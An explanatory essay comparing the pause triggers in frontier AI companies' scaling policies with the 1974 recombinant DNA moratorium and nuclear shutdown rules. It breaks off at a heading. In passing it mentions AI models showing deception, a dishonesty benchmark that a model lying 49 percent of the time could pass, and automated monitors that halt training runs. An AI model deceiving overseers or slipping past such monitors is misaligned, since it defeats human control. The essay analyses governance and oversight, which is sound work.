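# Pause triggers in AI scaling policies compared with earlier moratoria and shutdown orders

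## What is a pause trigger, and why might it set AI policies apart?

A pause trigger is a condition, written in advance, that obliges someone to stop an activity once the condition is met. Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have published policies with such conditions. In outline, a company promises to stop releasing a model, or stop building stronger ones, if the model turns out to be able to do certain dangerous things and the company does not yet have the protections to handle that. Defenders of these policies think the triggers separate them from older self-regulation, in which people doing hazardous work promised to be careful and the work kept growing. Scientists, funders and regulators have all halted dangerous work before, so a rough test of that claim is how often a halt has actually stopped the people who wrote it.

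The policies concern frontier AI models, the most advanced of their day. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes frontier systems as general-purpose, unlike the narrow systems for which most AI risk standards were designed. A developer trains such a model by adjusting a vast set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defined "scaling" in its September 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* as making models broadly more capable, whether with more computing power or with better algorithms.

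Developers can predict that their next model will be better overall, but they are much worse at predicting which particular skills it will have. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of spontaneously acquiring a rocket boost. Developers use scaling policies to try to plan for such surprises. METR, the nonprofit that first promoted the idea, defines a scaling policy in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) as a statement of how much capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and of the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes these policies as the first frameworks for managing catastrophic risk that major AI companies shared with the public.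 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had one by December 2025, only eight of which set conditions for halting development.

### How an if-then commitment works

Most of these policies rest on what Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, calls if-then commitments. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to prepare them. He then works through an example.

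A pause trigger starts with a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In his example, a model reaches the threshold if it can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological weapon. The person would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and their chance of success would be above about 10 percent. The developer tests its models, and if one has reached the threshold, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract such advice. It must also store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these requirements should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that, in practice, this probably means pausing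 development once warning signs appear. Work can resume when the safeguards are ready, so the policy sets the condition for ending the pause in advance.

It is hard to test whether a model has crossed the threshold. The direct test would be to give novices the model and see whether they built and released a weapon, and nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can run a laboratory version with a harmless stand-in, but it is slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote, the usual method was to set the model a much easier task, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on the easy task is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may be over it or still some way short. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, with safeguards required once tests suggest the threshold is near. Even so, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology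 tests, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not support a strong argument that it was high. Under a voluntary policy, the company that would have to stop is also the one that decides, on evidence like this, whether the condition holds.

The designers also left room for an escape clause, which lets a developer continue even when its policy's condition for pausing is met. They worried that careful developers would stop and careless ones would take the lead. METR suggested that a developer might keep scaling if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptable and had exhausted other ways of reducing that risk, provided that it told its employees, its board and the state that its own scaling was no longer safe.

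### The case for a difference in kind

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, made the case most directly in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), which argued against campaigners who wanted an immediate pause in AI development. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some idea of what conditions must be met before work resumes, so Hubinger told them to get those conditions written into the policies. He argued that a policy with thresholds and targets gives a company or government something definite to do, which a call to "pause" does not.

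He also thought companies would be more willing to sign before the dangerous model exists, because they give up possible future gains far more readily than gains they already have. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper adds a political reason for if-then commitments, which is that people can support them without agreeing on when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Those who think the capabilities are imminent expect a commitment to force safeguards soon, while those who think they are decades off expect it to require little more than some tests.

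Neither writer set out to compare AI policies with older self-regulation, but their points support a comparison. Outsiders can hardly ever show that a company has broken a general promise to be careful, because the company decides afresh each time what care requires, usually with money already at stake. With a trigger, the company states publicly and in advance what would require it to pause. If that condition is met and the work continues, anyone can see that the company has broken its word. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), identify two benefits of such a promise. It makes releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to the company's reputation, and a company that did pause would credibly signal that it thought the danger serious. A reader's comment on a Center for AI Safety newsletter adds possible legal consequences, such as liability for deceptive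 advertising if the company had used its safety promises to sell a product.

A trigger may also improve safeguards without ever causing a halt. Anthropic hoped its policy would act as a "forcing function", making staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. The company credits the policy with its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Karnofsky, who by then worked there, agrees in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that without the policy, Anthropic would not have reached the same resistance to misuse. Both are judging their own work, and Karnofsky disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through the marriage. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because a company that dreads having to stop has a reason to finish its safeguards on time, as the designers wanted.

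None of these writers claimed that voluntary triggers would be enough, although a reader would infer that from the words "pauses done right". METR expected them to be insufficient from the start, and Karnofsky warned in his paper against expecting them to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. Early in 2025 a commenter under Hubinger's post objected that its title fits only policies backed by regulation, and Hubinger answered that his plan had always required governments to step in. In 2026 Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the effort.

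### The charge that triggers legitimize scaling

Siméon Campos, posting as simeon_c (2023), argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that companies should state how much risk they will accept before they set triggers. He had spent some months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power. In ordinary risk management, an organization first states how much harm it will accept and how often, then shows that its activity stays below that level. He cites the US standard for reactor designs, a theoretical frequency of core damage of one in 10,000 years. Scaling policies skip this step and define triggers by what a model can do. One of METR's illustrations was a model that could make most people with a life-sciences degree about as effective at developing a bioweapon as specialists with a PhD. Campos asks whether it would be acceptable for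 the model to do this for only a tenth of them, which no one can answer without a stated level of acceptable risk. Nor can anyone hold a company to the word "unlikely", because it might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

He calls the escape clause a "white knight clause" and thinks it nullifies the commitment. Every developer believes the world is safer with itself in the lead, so each can invoke the clause in good conscience.

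Campos's charge about legitimacy builds on both points. The phrase "responsible scaling" assumes that scaling will continue, before anyone has run a test that might count against it. He expected companies to press governments to adopt a weak version of the framework, and officials to accept it. Officials would struggle to judge the details that separate a strict policy from a lax one, and the lax one would seem to offer safety without slowing progress. If he is right, a trigger that never fires is worse than no trigger, since it makes continued scaling look supervised.

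Campos's complaint about missing risk levels is accurate, but harder to act on than he acknowledges. Engineers can estimate the risk of core damage because they know a great deal about how reactors fail, and Campos says that nobody understands AI models in that way. He responds that nuclear engineers began making estimates when their data were poor, and that such deep ignorance about AI models is a reason not to proceed.

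The two camps were closer on legitimacy than their titles suggest. Replying to Campos, Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but said they disagreed about whether adopting them makes good regulation easier or harder to get. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind the policies, sided with Hubinger in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), arguing that the policies would "legitimize the idea that serious precautions can be necessary". Events so far partly support each side. Williams and Freund note that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that no regulation requiring developers to pause under stated circumstances had come close to passing. On his account, lawmakers adopted the idea of a published framework but not a required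 pause.

Another objection, raised by one participant in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. The participant was responding to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to remove its promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* had called that promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Thresholds can also shift in practice without any formal change. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical trigger from 2020, under which development stops if a model shows what looks like deception, and argues that models have by now met it or nearly so. This is only suggestive, since the same person invented the trigger and judged whether it was met.

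Karnofsky argues in defence that rigid promises about a fast-moving field can tie a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety. He has a point about badly aimed promises, but the objection still stands. A company that sets a voluntary trigger can also remove it, and will feel the strongest pressure to do so just when the trigger is about to apply.

### Four kinds of halt

People doing dangerous work can declare an immediate halt to it. In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg called for a moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, which join genetic material from different organisms, and pledged not to do those experiments themselves.

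A funder can halt work by withholding money. From 2014 to 2017, the US government paused its funding for selected gain-of-function research, meaning experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful.

A regulator can order a shutdown, and anyone with the authority can set conditions in advance that require one. US nuclear power uses both methods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down or stay shut down, and reactor licences contain limiting conditions for operation, which require a shutdown or a specified remedy when safety equipment falls below a stated level.

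Reactor operators worked under pause triggers long before AI developers wrote any. Triggers may therefore set AI scaling policies apart from the biologists' moratorium of 1974, but not from reactor licences. Scaling policies are unusual because the same company writes the trigger, decides whether it has been reached, and must stop if it has.

### A yardstick for every case

Seven questions make these halts comparable.

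1. Who wrote the halt?
2. Who had to stop?
3. Did the condition exist beforehand?
4. Who judged that the condition held?
5. What did the halt leave out?
6. What did stopping cost, and who paid?
7. Who could lift the halt, and on what terms?

METR's 2023 checklist for a good policy overlaps with this list. It covers which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, whether the developer is prepared to pause, and how outsiders could verify that the developer keeps its commitments. It doesn't specify who decides that protections have improved enough for work to resume.

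A halt bound its author if the first two answers are the same people or organization, and if they stopped something they would otherwise have done and lost something by stopping. The other answers show how tightly the author was bound. An author who alone decides whether the condition is met, exempts the work that matters most, or can lift the halt at will is only loosely bound. Scientists who give up experiments they never planned to do have not bound themselves, and neither has an agency whose pause falls entirely on other people's laboratories, even if the pause makes the world safer.

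If a model crosses a threshold and the safeguards are ready, the policy does not require a halt, so the company can continue without breaking its promise. Such a case provides little evidence of whether the company would stop when required. The more informative cases are those in which a model crossed a threshold, or nearly did, and the safeguards were not ready.

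## What do today's AI frameworks promise to stop, and when?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Four more signed later. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to set thresholds at which it would consider a model's severe risks intolerable, and to publish a framework explaining what it would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

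A company gives up much more by stopping development than by withholding a release, because it also loses the next model. It can still use a withheld model in-house and to help build a successor. The Seoul text covers both development and release, but each signatory chooses its own thresholds, so each company's actual promise depends on its framework. OpenAI (2025), for example, pointed to its Preparedness Framework when it reported on its Seoul commitments.

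### Anthropic's promise to delay

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. In it, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

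The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do is clearest for biological weapons. One threshold covers AI that could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to design a new weapon. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose AI reaches this threshold make a strong argument that attackers could not misuse or steal the model. It expects this to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, a level that should stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic itself plans only to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It does not promise to stop if it carries out this plan but falls short of its recommendation.

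Anthropic's promises to delay are in Appendix A, which covers commitments related to competitors, and apply only to "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

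For the second test, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the normal rate, meaning two years' progress in one. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubled progress would be an 81-fold gain in a year. In July Anthropic added that overall progress must accelerate, so it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made research much faster but other obstacles held overall progress steady.

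Once it has such a model, or is about to, the appendix sets out what it owes in three scenarios.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has one. The duty also ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Delaying shrinks that lead, so if the nearest rival were five months behind and kept working, the duty would end in somewhat less than five months, even if Anthropic's safeguards were not ready.

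**Competitors have strong safety measures.** In this scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, as far as it can tell, and will delay development and deployment until it does. This duty applies whether or not Anthropic has a lead, but it no longer applies if even one relevant competitor can't make that argument.

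**General upleveling** applies when one competitor has adopted a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match it, but "will not necessarily delay".

These scenarios leave out the case that worried the designers of scaling policies most, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, however dangerous its own model is. Uncertainty also tends to make a halt less likely, because the first two scenarios require clear or strong evidence about what competitors are doing. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgment.

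Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. In an April 2026 note on the policy, it explained that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. A company has that freedom without any policy, so the addition describes Anthropic's intentions but doesn't commit it to anything.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on risk and any plans that follow. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risk that other developers already impose, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic must also describe its competitors' position in the report and explain how the comparison affected its decision. This preserves part of METR's original idea that a developer using an escape clause should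 have to say so. But the board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the change until the day it takes effect.

### OpenAI's halt at the Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases the duty to stop on two capability levels. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It applies the levels to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

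When a model reaches High, OpenAI can keep training it under stricter security but must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. In cybersecurity, it must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it in-house on a large scale. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In all three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

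The Critical level is high. For self-improvement, one sign would be a gain as large as that from OpenAI's o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, with that pace holding for several months. In cybersecurity, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

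It is less clear when work may resume. On a literal reading of "specified", OpenAI could restart once it had written down which safeguards it needed. Elsewhere OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, so the more natural reading is that they must also be working. Neither passage sets a standard for how sure the company must be. OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what sufficient minimization means when it announced this version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about the restart condition, since OpenAI gives examples of safeguards and tests but adds that they are not a definitive checklist.

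People inside OpenAI make all of these decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several departments, reviews the tests and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. The group has instructions to keep its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as it can while still reducing the risk, so it would probably look for something narrower than a halt to all development.

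OpenAI had expected to revise the framework again before any model reached Critical. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. But in September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the company's Astra model at Critical using the 2025 definition. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results.) OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. If it adopts this as a rule, it will need a written safety argument to continue such a run even when no model has crossed a threshold.

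OpenAI already uses a narrower trigger, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For models at least as capable as one called Sol, automated monitors watch reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who "are expected to pause the activity" if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Doubt therefore leads to a halt, which it does not in Anthropic's appendix, but the halt applies to a single activity rather than to the development of a model.

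OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. Its highest tier for cyberattacks matches the Preparedness Framework's Critical definition almost word for word, but its explicit commitment to stop applies to release. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI "may" approve continued development and internal use. A reader can infer that unacceptable risk should also stop development, but the explicit instruction to do so is in the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

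### Firm and loose promises elsewhere

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for hazardous capabilities Critical Capability Levels. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it wrote that its response to a model with insufficient safeguards "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". It was firmer about general release, which would go ahead only if a corporate governance body judged the safety case adequate.

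Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, the main changes were to add lower "tracked" levels, which prompt assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and to raise the company's security standard against misuse. Neither change adds a duty to halt. Google applied both tracked and critical levels in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October.

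Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI set out their promises in frameworks published in 2025, and later revisions may have changed the wording. Microsoft made the simplest promise. If it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, it would pause development and deployment until mitigation practices caught up. The executives responsible for its AI governance programme would decide.

Meta promised not to release a high-risk model, meaning one that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack, until it had reduced the risk to moderate. It promised to stop developing a critical-risk model, meaning one that would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios and whose risk Meta could not mitigate in the setting where it planned to deploy the model. Development could resume when Meta found adequate mitigations, or when it found that other barriers to an actual catastrophe remained.

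Amazon promised not to deploy a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards, but it remained free to train that model and its successors.

xAI gave numbers for release, which is rare in these documents. Its models had to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted queries in its tests, and had to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The numbers are easy to check, though a company could meet the second with a model that lies in 49 percent of cases. xAI added that it would temporarily shut down a running system if leaving it on would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the chance of a catastrophe. That clause deals with an emergency after the model is already in use, and gives xAI no duty to stop training.

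The table compares the main clauses. The rows for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI are based on their 2025 frameworks, and the row for Google DeepMind is based on its February 2025 wording on holds.

| Developer | Trigger | Who decides | What stops | Restart condition | Allowance for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Highly capable model, plus a clear lead or rivals with strong safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Will delay" development and deployment | Strong safety argument or loss of the lead; in the second scenario, protection equal to rivals' | No promised delay if a close rival has weak safeguards |
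| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | Leadership, on internal advice | High: release. Critical: "halt further development" | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk; for Critical, a specified standard | "Could adjust" safeguards, on conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Critical level without sufficient safeguards | Corporate governance body, for release | Release or development "may" go on hold | Adequate safeguards | Adoption may depend on other developers |
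| Microsoft | Risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Executives responsible for AI governance | "Will pause" development and deployment | Mitigation practices catch up | Compares the model with available tools |
| Meta | High or critical risk | Senior leaders | High: release. Critical: development | Risk down to moderate for release; adequate mitigations or other barriers for development | Critical only if the model "uniquely" enables the harm |
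| Amazon | Critical capability threshold | Senior leaders | "Will not deploy" | Appropriate safeguards | Compares the model with public tools |
| xAI | Failed release test, or likely catastrophe from a running system | xAI | Release, or the running system | Passing the test, or a more targeted response | None in the shutdown clause |

### Escape clauses about rivals

OpenAI's framework makes a narrower allowance for rivals' conduct than Anthropic's does. A section on marginal risk lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases or develops a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

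The two companies in effect assign the burden of proof in opposite ways. Anthropic's policy requires a delay only if the company has good evidence that its rivals are behind or careful. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards by default, and the company needs good evidence that a rival is careless before it can relax them. OpenAI's policy is therefore stricter when neither company knows much about the other's unreleased models, which is presumably most of the time.

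OpenAI's conditions still do little to stop it from relaxing its safeguards. Once a careless rival has released a dangerous model, OpenAI can plausibly argue that relaxing its own safeguards adds little to the total risk. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival should keep two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other indefinitely, but it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to the conduct of the worst developer whose actions it can confirm. It is also unclear how the clause would apply to a halt, since OpenAI describes adjusting safeguards, not resuming development without them.

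Google DeepMind kept a broader escape clause. In February 2025 it wrote that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. It set no standard of evidence for that decision and, unlike OpenAI, no minimum level of protection relative to its rivals.

A developer can also allow for rivals less visibly, through the way it measures a threshold. In its 2025 framework, Microsoft considered how much a model helped beyond existing tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amazon similarly compared its models with publicly available tools. Each time a rival publishes a stronger model, the same capability adds less, so a model that would once have required a halt might no longer do so. Meta's word "uniquely" could have the same effect, because a model is not unique if a competitor already offers an equal one.

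Some thresholds avoid this problem by using a baseline from a fixed year, so a rival's release in 2026 does not affect the comparison. For its High level in biology, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021. The baseline for Anthropic's threshold on new biological weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

### How much of the Seoul promise the frameworks carry over

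Most of today's frameworks still restrict the release of dangerous models. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon wrote that they would withhold a model if they had not adequately reduced its risks. Google DeepMind made general release conditional on a safety case, and xAI set tests for deployment. Anthropic's written duty to delay release depends on its competitors, although the company says it expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends for known biological weapons.

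The promise not to develop is weaker than the promise not to deploy. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta stated it firmly, Google DeepMind described it as something that might happen, and Anthropic attached conditions about its competitors. In the 2025 texts, Amazon's commitment covered only deployment, and xAI's covered only deployment and the shutdown of running systems. METR counted eight developers with conditions for halting development, but its entry for Anthropic was based on version 2.2, which had the old promise to pause.

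The Seoul text contains no exception for a developer whose rivals continue. Anthropic could reply that each signatory may define its own thresholds, and that it could base them on the risk it adds to what others already impose. That reading is possible, but it greatly weakens the promise not to develop a model "at all", because a signatory could then build almost anything that a rival was about to build anyway.

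The Chinese developer Zhipu signed in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI, also Chinese, joined later, but none of the twelve companies METR listed in December 2025 was Chinese. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed developer, did not sign but published a framework with a stop clause in July 2025, together with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones and calls for suspending development, deployment or both when a model is in the red zone.

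## Did the authors of the 1974 Berg letter stop their own work?

Some of the letter's eleven signatories, all American biologists, stopped part of their work. Their pledge covered two kinds of experiment and left them free to do a good deal of other research with the same technique. There is good evidence that two of them, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, gave up work they had wanted to do, though Berg had already stopped more than two years before the letter.

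After joining DNA from two organisms, a biologist usually puts the recombinant DNA into a bacterium. The bacterium copies it whenever it divides, so one altered cell soon becomes a clone, a colony of identical cells that all carry the foreign gene.

### The experiment Berg gave up in 1971

Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into the bacterium *E. coli*, which would copy them for the laboratory to study. She described the plan in June 1971 on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and it alarmed her instructor, Robert Pollack (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain with tumour-virus genes might spread them from person to person. Pollack telephoned Berg and urged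 him to stop.

Nobody knew whether SV40 could harm people. The virus had contaminated some early polio vaccine, and Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, notes that the several million recipients showed no obvious change in cancer rates. That was reassuring, but it was little help in predicting what the virus's genes might do inside a gut bacterium. Laboratories were also poor at containing viruses. When Berg had his staff tested in 1973, all of them had antibodies to SV40.

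Berg saw no real danger at first, but after asking other scientists what they thought, he decided late in 1971 that his laboratory would not put SV40 into *E. coli*. By then his colleague David Jackson had joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome. It was the first DNA molecule made from two unrelated species, and nobody in the laboratory tried to grow it in a living cell. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis, also at Stanford, found a much easier way to join DNA, using the enzyme EcoRI. Mertz made new SV40 hybrids this way, then destroyed them in a steam steriliser without testing whether bacteria would copy them.

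Because of this decision, the laboratory missed a major discovery. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), applied the EcoRI method to bacterial plasmids, which caused less alarm than tumour viruses. In March 1973 they showed that *E. coli* would copy the joined DNA. By October they and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had cloned frog DNA in bacteria. Morrow had not told Berg about the experiment, and Berg was upset because his group had lost its priority in gene cloning. Yi argues that Berg's suspension had inadvertently given Cohen and Boyer their opportunity.

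Berg and Mertz gave the clearest example of self-restraint in this episode. They had the materials and the method, but they stopped voluntarily before anyone had called for a moratorium, and rivals made the discovery instead.

### What the signatories agreed to put off

Boyer described the new method at a conference in June 1973, and someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. Meanwhile, other scientists were phoning him to ask for materials. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some of them planned the same tumour-virus experiment he had given up. Berg recalled that when he asked such callers about the risks, he found they had not thought about them at all (quoted in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*, 2025).

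In April 1974 Berg met Baltimore, James Watson, Daniel Nathans, Sherman Weissman, Norton Zinder and Richard Roblin at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Zinder reportedly said that if they had any guts, they would tell people not to do these experiments. Boyer, Cohen, Davis and David Hogness later added their names to the letter. The Academy released it on 18 July, and it appeared in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's journal.

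The signatories asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment:

- making new plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to an antibiotic, or the ability to make a toxin, where the strain had no such ability before
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA

The signatories treated ordinary animal DNA more leniently. They said scientists should "carefully weigh" plans to join it to a plasmid, or to a phage (a virus that infects bacteria), because animal chromosomes might contain sequences like those of tumour viruses. They therefore did not ask for a halt to the frog experiment, although its result had helped prompt their letter. They also placed no restrictions on virus research that did not involve joining viral DNA to other DNA.

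The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards, or until they had adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The signatories did not say how much evaluation would be enough, or who would judge it. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. In practice, that meeting became the condition for restarting work. According to Distillations, Watson had suggested announcing the meeting in the letter, partly to keep the delay short.

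### Who stopped, and what carried on

Berg and his fellow organiser Maxine Singer wrote that "the moratorium was universally observed" (Berg, 1995). The same words appear in Berg's *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) and in the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. These are probably one source rather than three, and the claim comes from people who had organised the halt and were proud of it. Neither Berg's 2004 account nor the library's mentions anyone checking what laboratories were doing.

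The claim may still be true. Yi documents the later breach of the NIH guidelines in detail but reports no experiment that broke the moratorium. The field was small, its researchers talked to each other, and many of them resented the letter, so a flagrant violation would probably have come out, though a quiet one might not have.

Baltimore is the best example of a signatory who stopped work because of the letter. He told Distillations that he had set aside his own polio studies using the new technique. The deferral covered those studies because polio is an animal virus.

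Berg had little left to stop, because he had already accepted the same restriction in 1971. The letter extended it to everyone else, which must have mattered to him, since others were by then planning the same experiment. His group could continue mapping the genes of the virus SV40 by cutting its DNA at known points, which the letter did not cover. Nathans was also using enzymes to cut up SV40 and study it, and he could continue too.

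Cohen and Boyer had already done their crucial experiments when the letter appeared. In *DNA cloning*, Cohen (2013) dates their first cloning paper to November 1973 and says that he and Annie Chang reported combining genes from unrelated bacteria a few months later. That second experiment moved a drug-resistance plasmid from *Staphylococcus* into *E. coli*, so the letter did restrict the kind of work Cohen was doing. He may well have given something up by his pledge, but neither Fredrickson nor Yi identifies an experiment that he or Boyer dropped. Both men could go on cloning animal DNA if they judged it safe.

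The letter restricted Hogness, another Stanford biochemist, even less. He was working with fruit-fly DNA, and the signatories had asked researchers only to weigh such experiments carefully, so he could sign and continue his work without breaking his word. By the time the signatories wrote the letter, researchers had already joined fruit-fly DNA to plasmids and phages, ready to put into *E. coli*.

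Neither history records an experiment that any of the remaining signatories (Davis, Watson, Weissman, Zinder and Roblin) gave up, so only two of the eleven made a documented sacrifice. These five may have given up experiments too, since people seldom write down the ones they decide not to do.

One of the best-documented cases of someone stopping work already under way is that of Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama who did not sign the letter. He sent its authors a 16-page reply and mailed hundreds of copies to other molecular biologists. In it, he pledged to stop his plasmid experiments and not to start any with animal viruses. He also argued for tighter restrictions.

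Some Europeans suspected the Americans of stopping everyone but themselves. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, quote a 1975 interview with Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, who recalled a colleague's complaint that the Americans had created "a closed shop". The colleague thought they had obtained the first interesting results and would probably go on exploring them while telling others to wait. Weissmann added that this was said "rightly or wrongly". The complaint had some basis, since the leading American groups had done their pioneering experiments before the halt and the signatories had left most animal DNA out of it. But it was unfair if it meant that Americans were breaking the moratorium, which nobody has shown, or that Europeans could do nothing, since Ken Murray's group in Edinburgh had already put mammalian DNA into a phage.

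### The patent application

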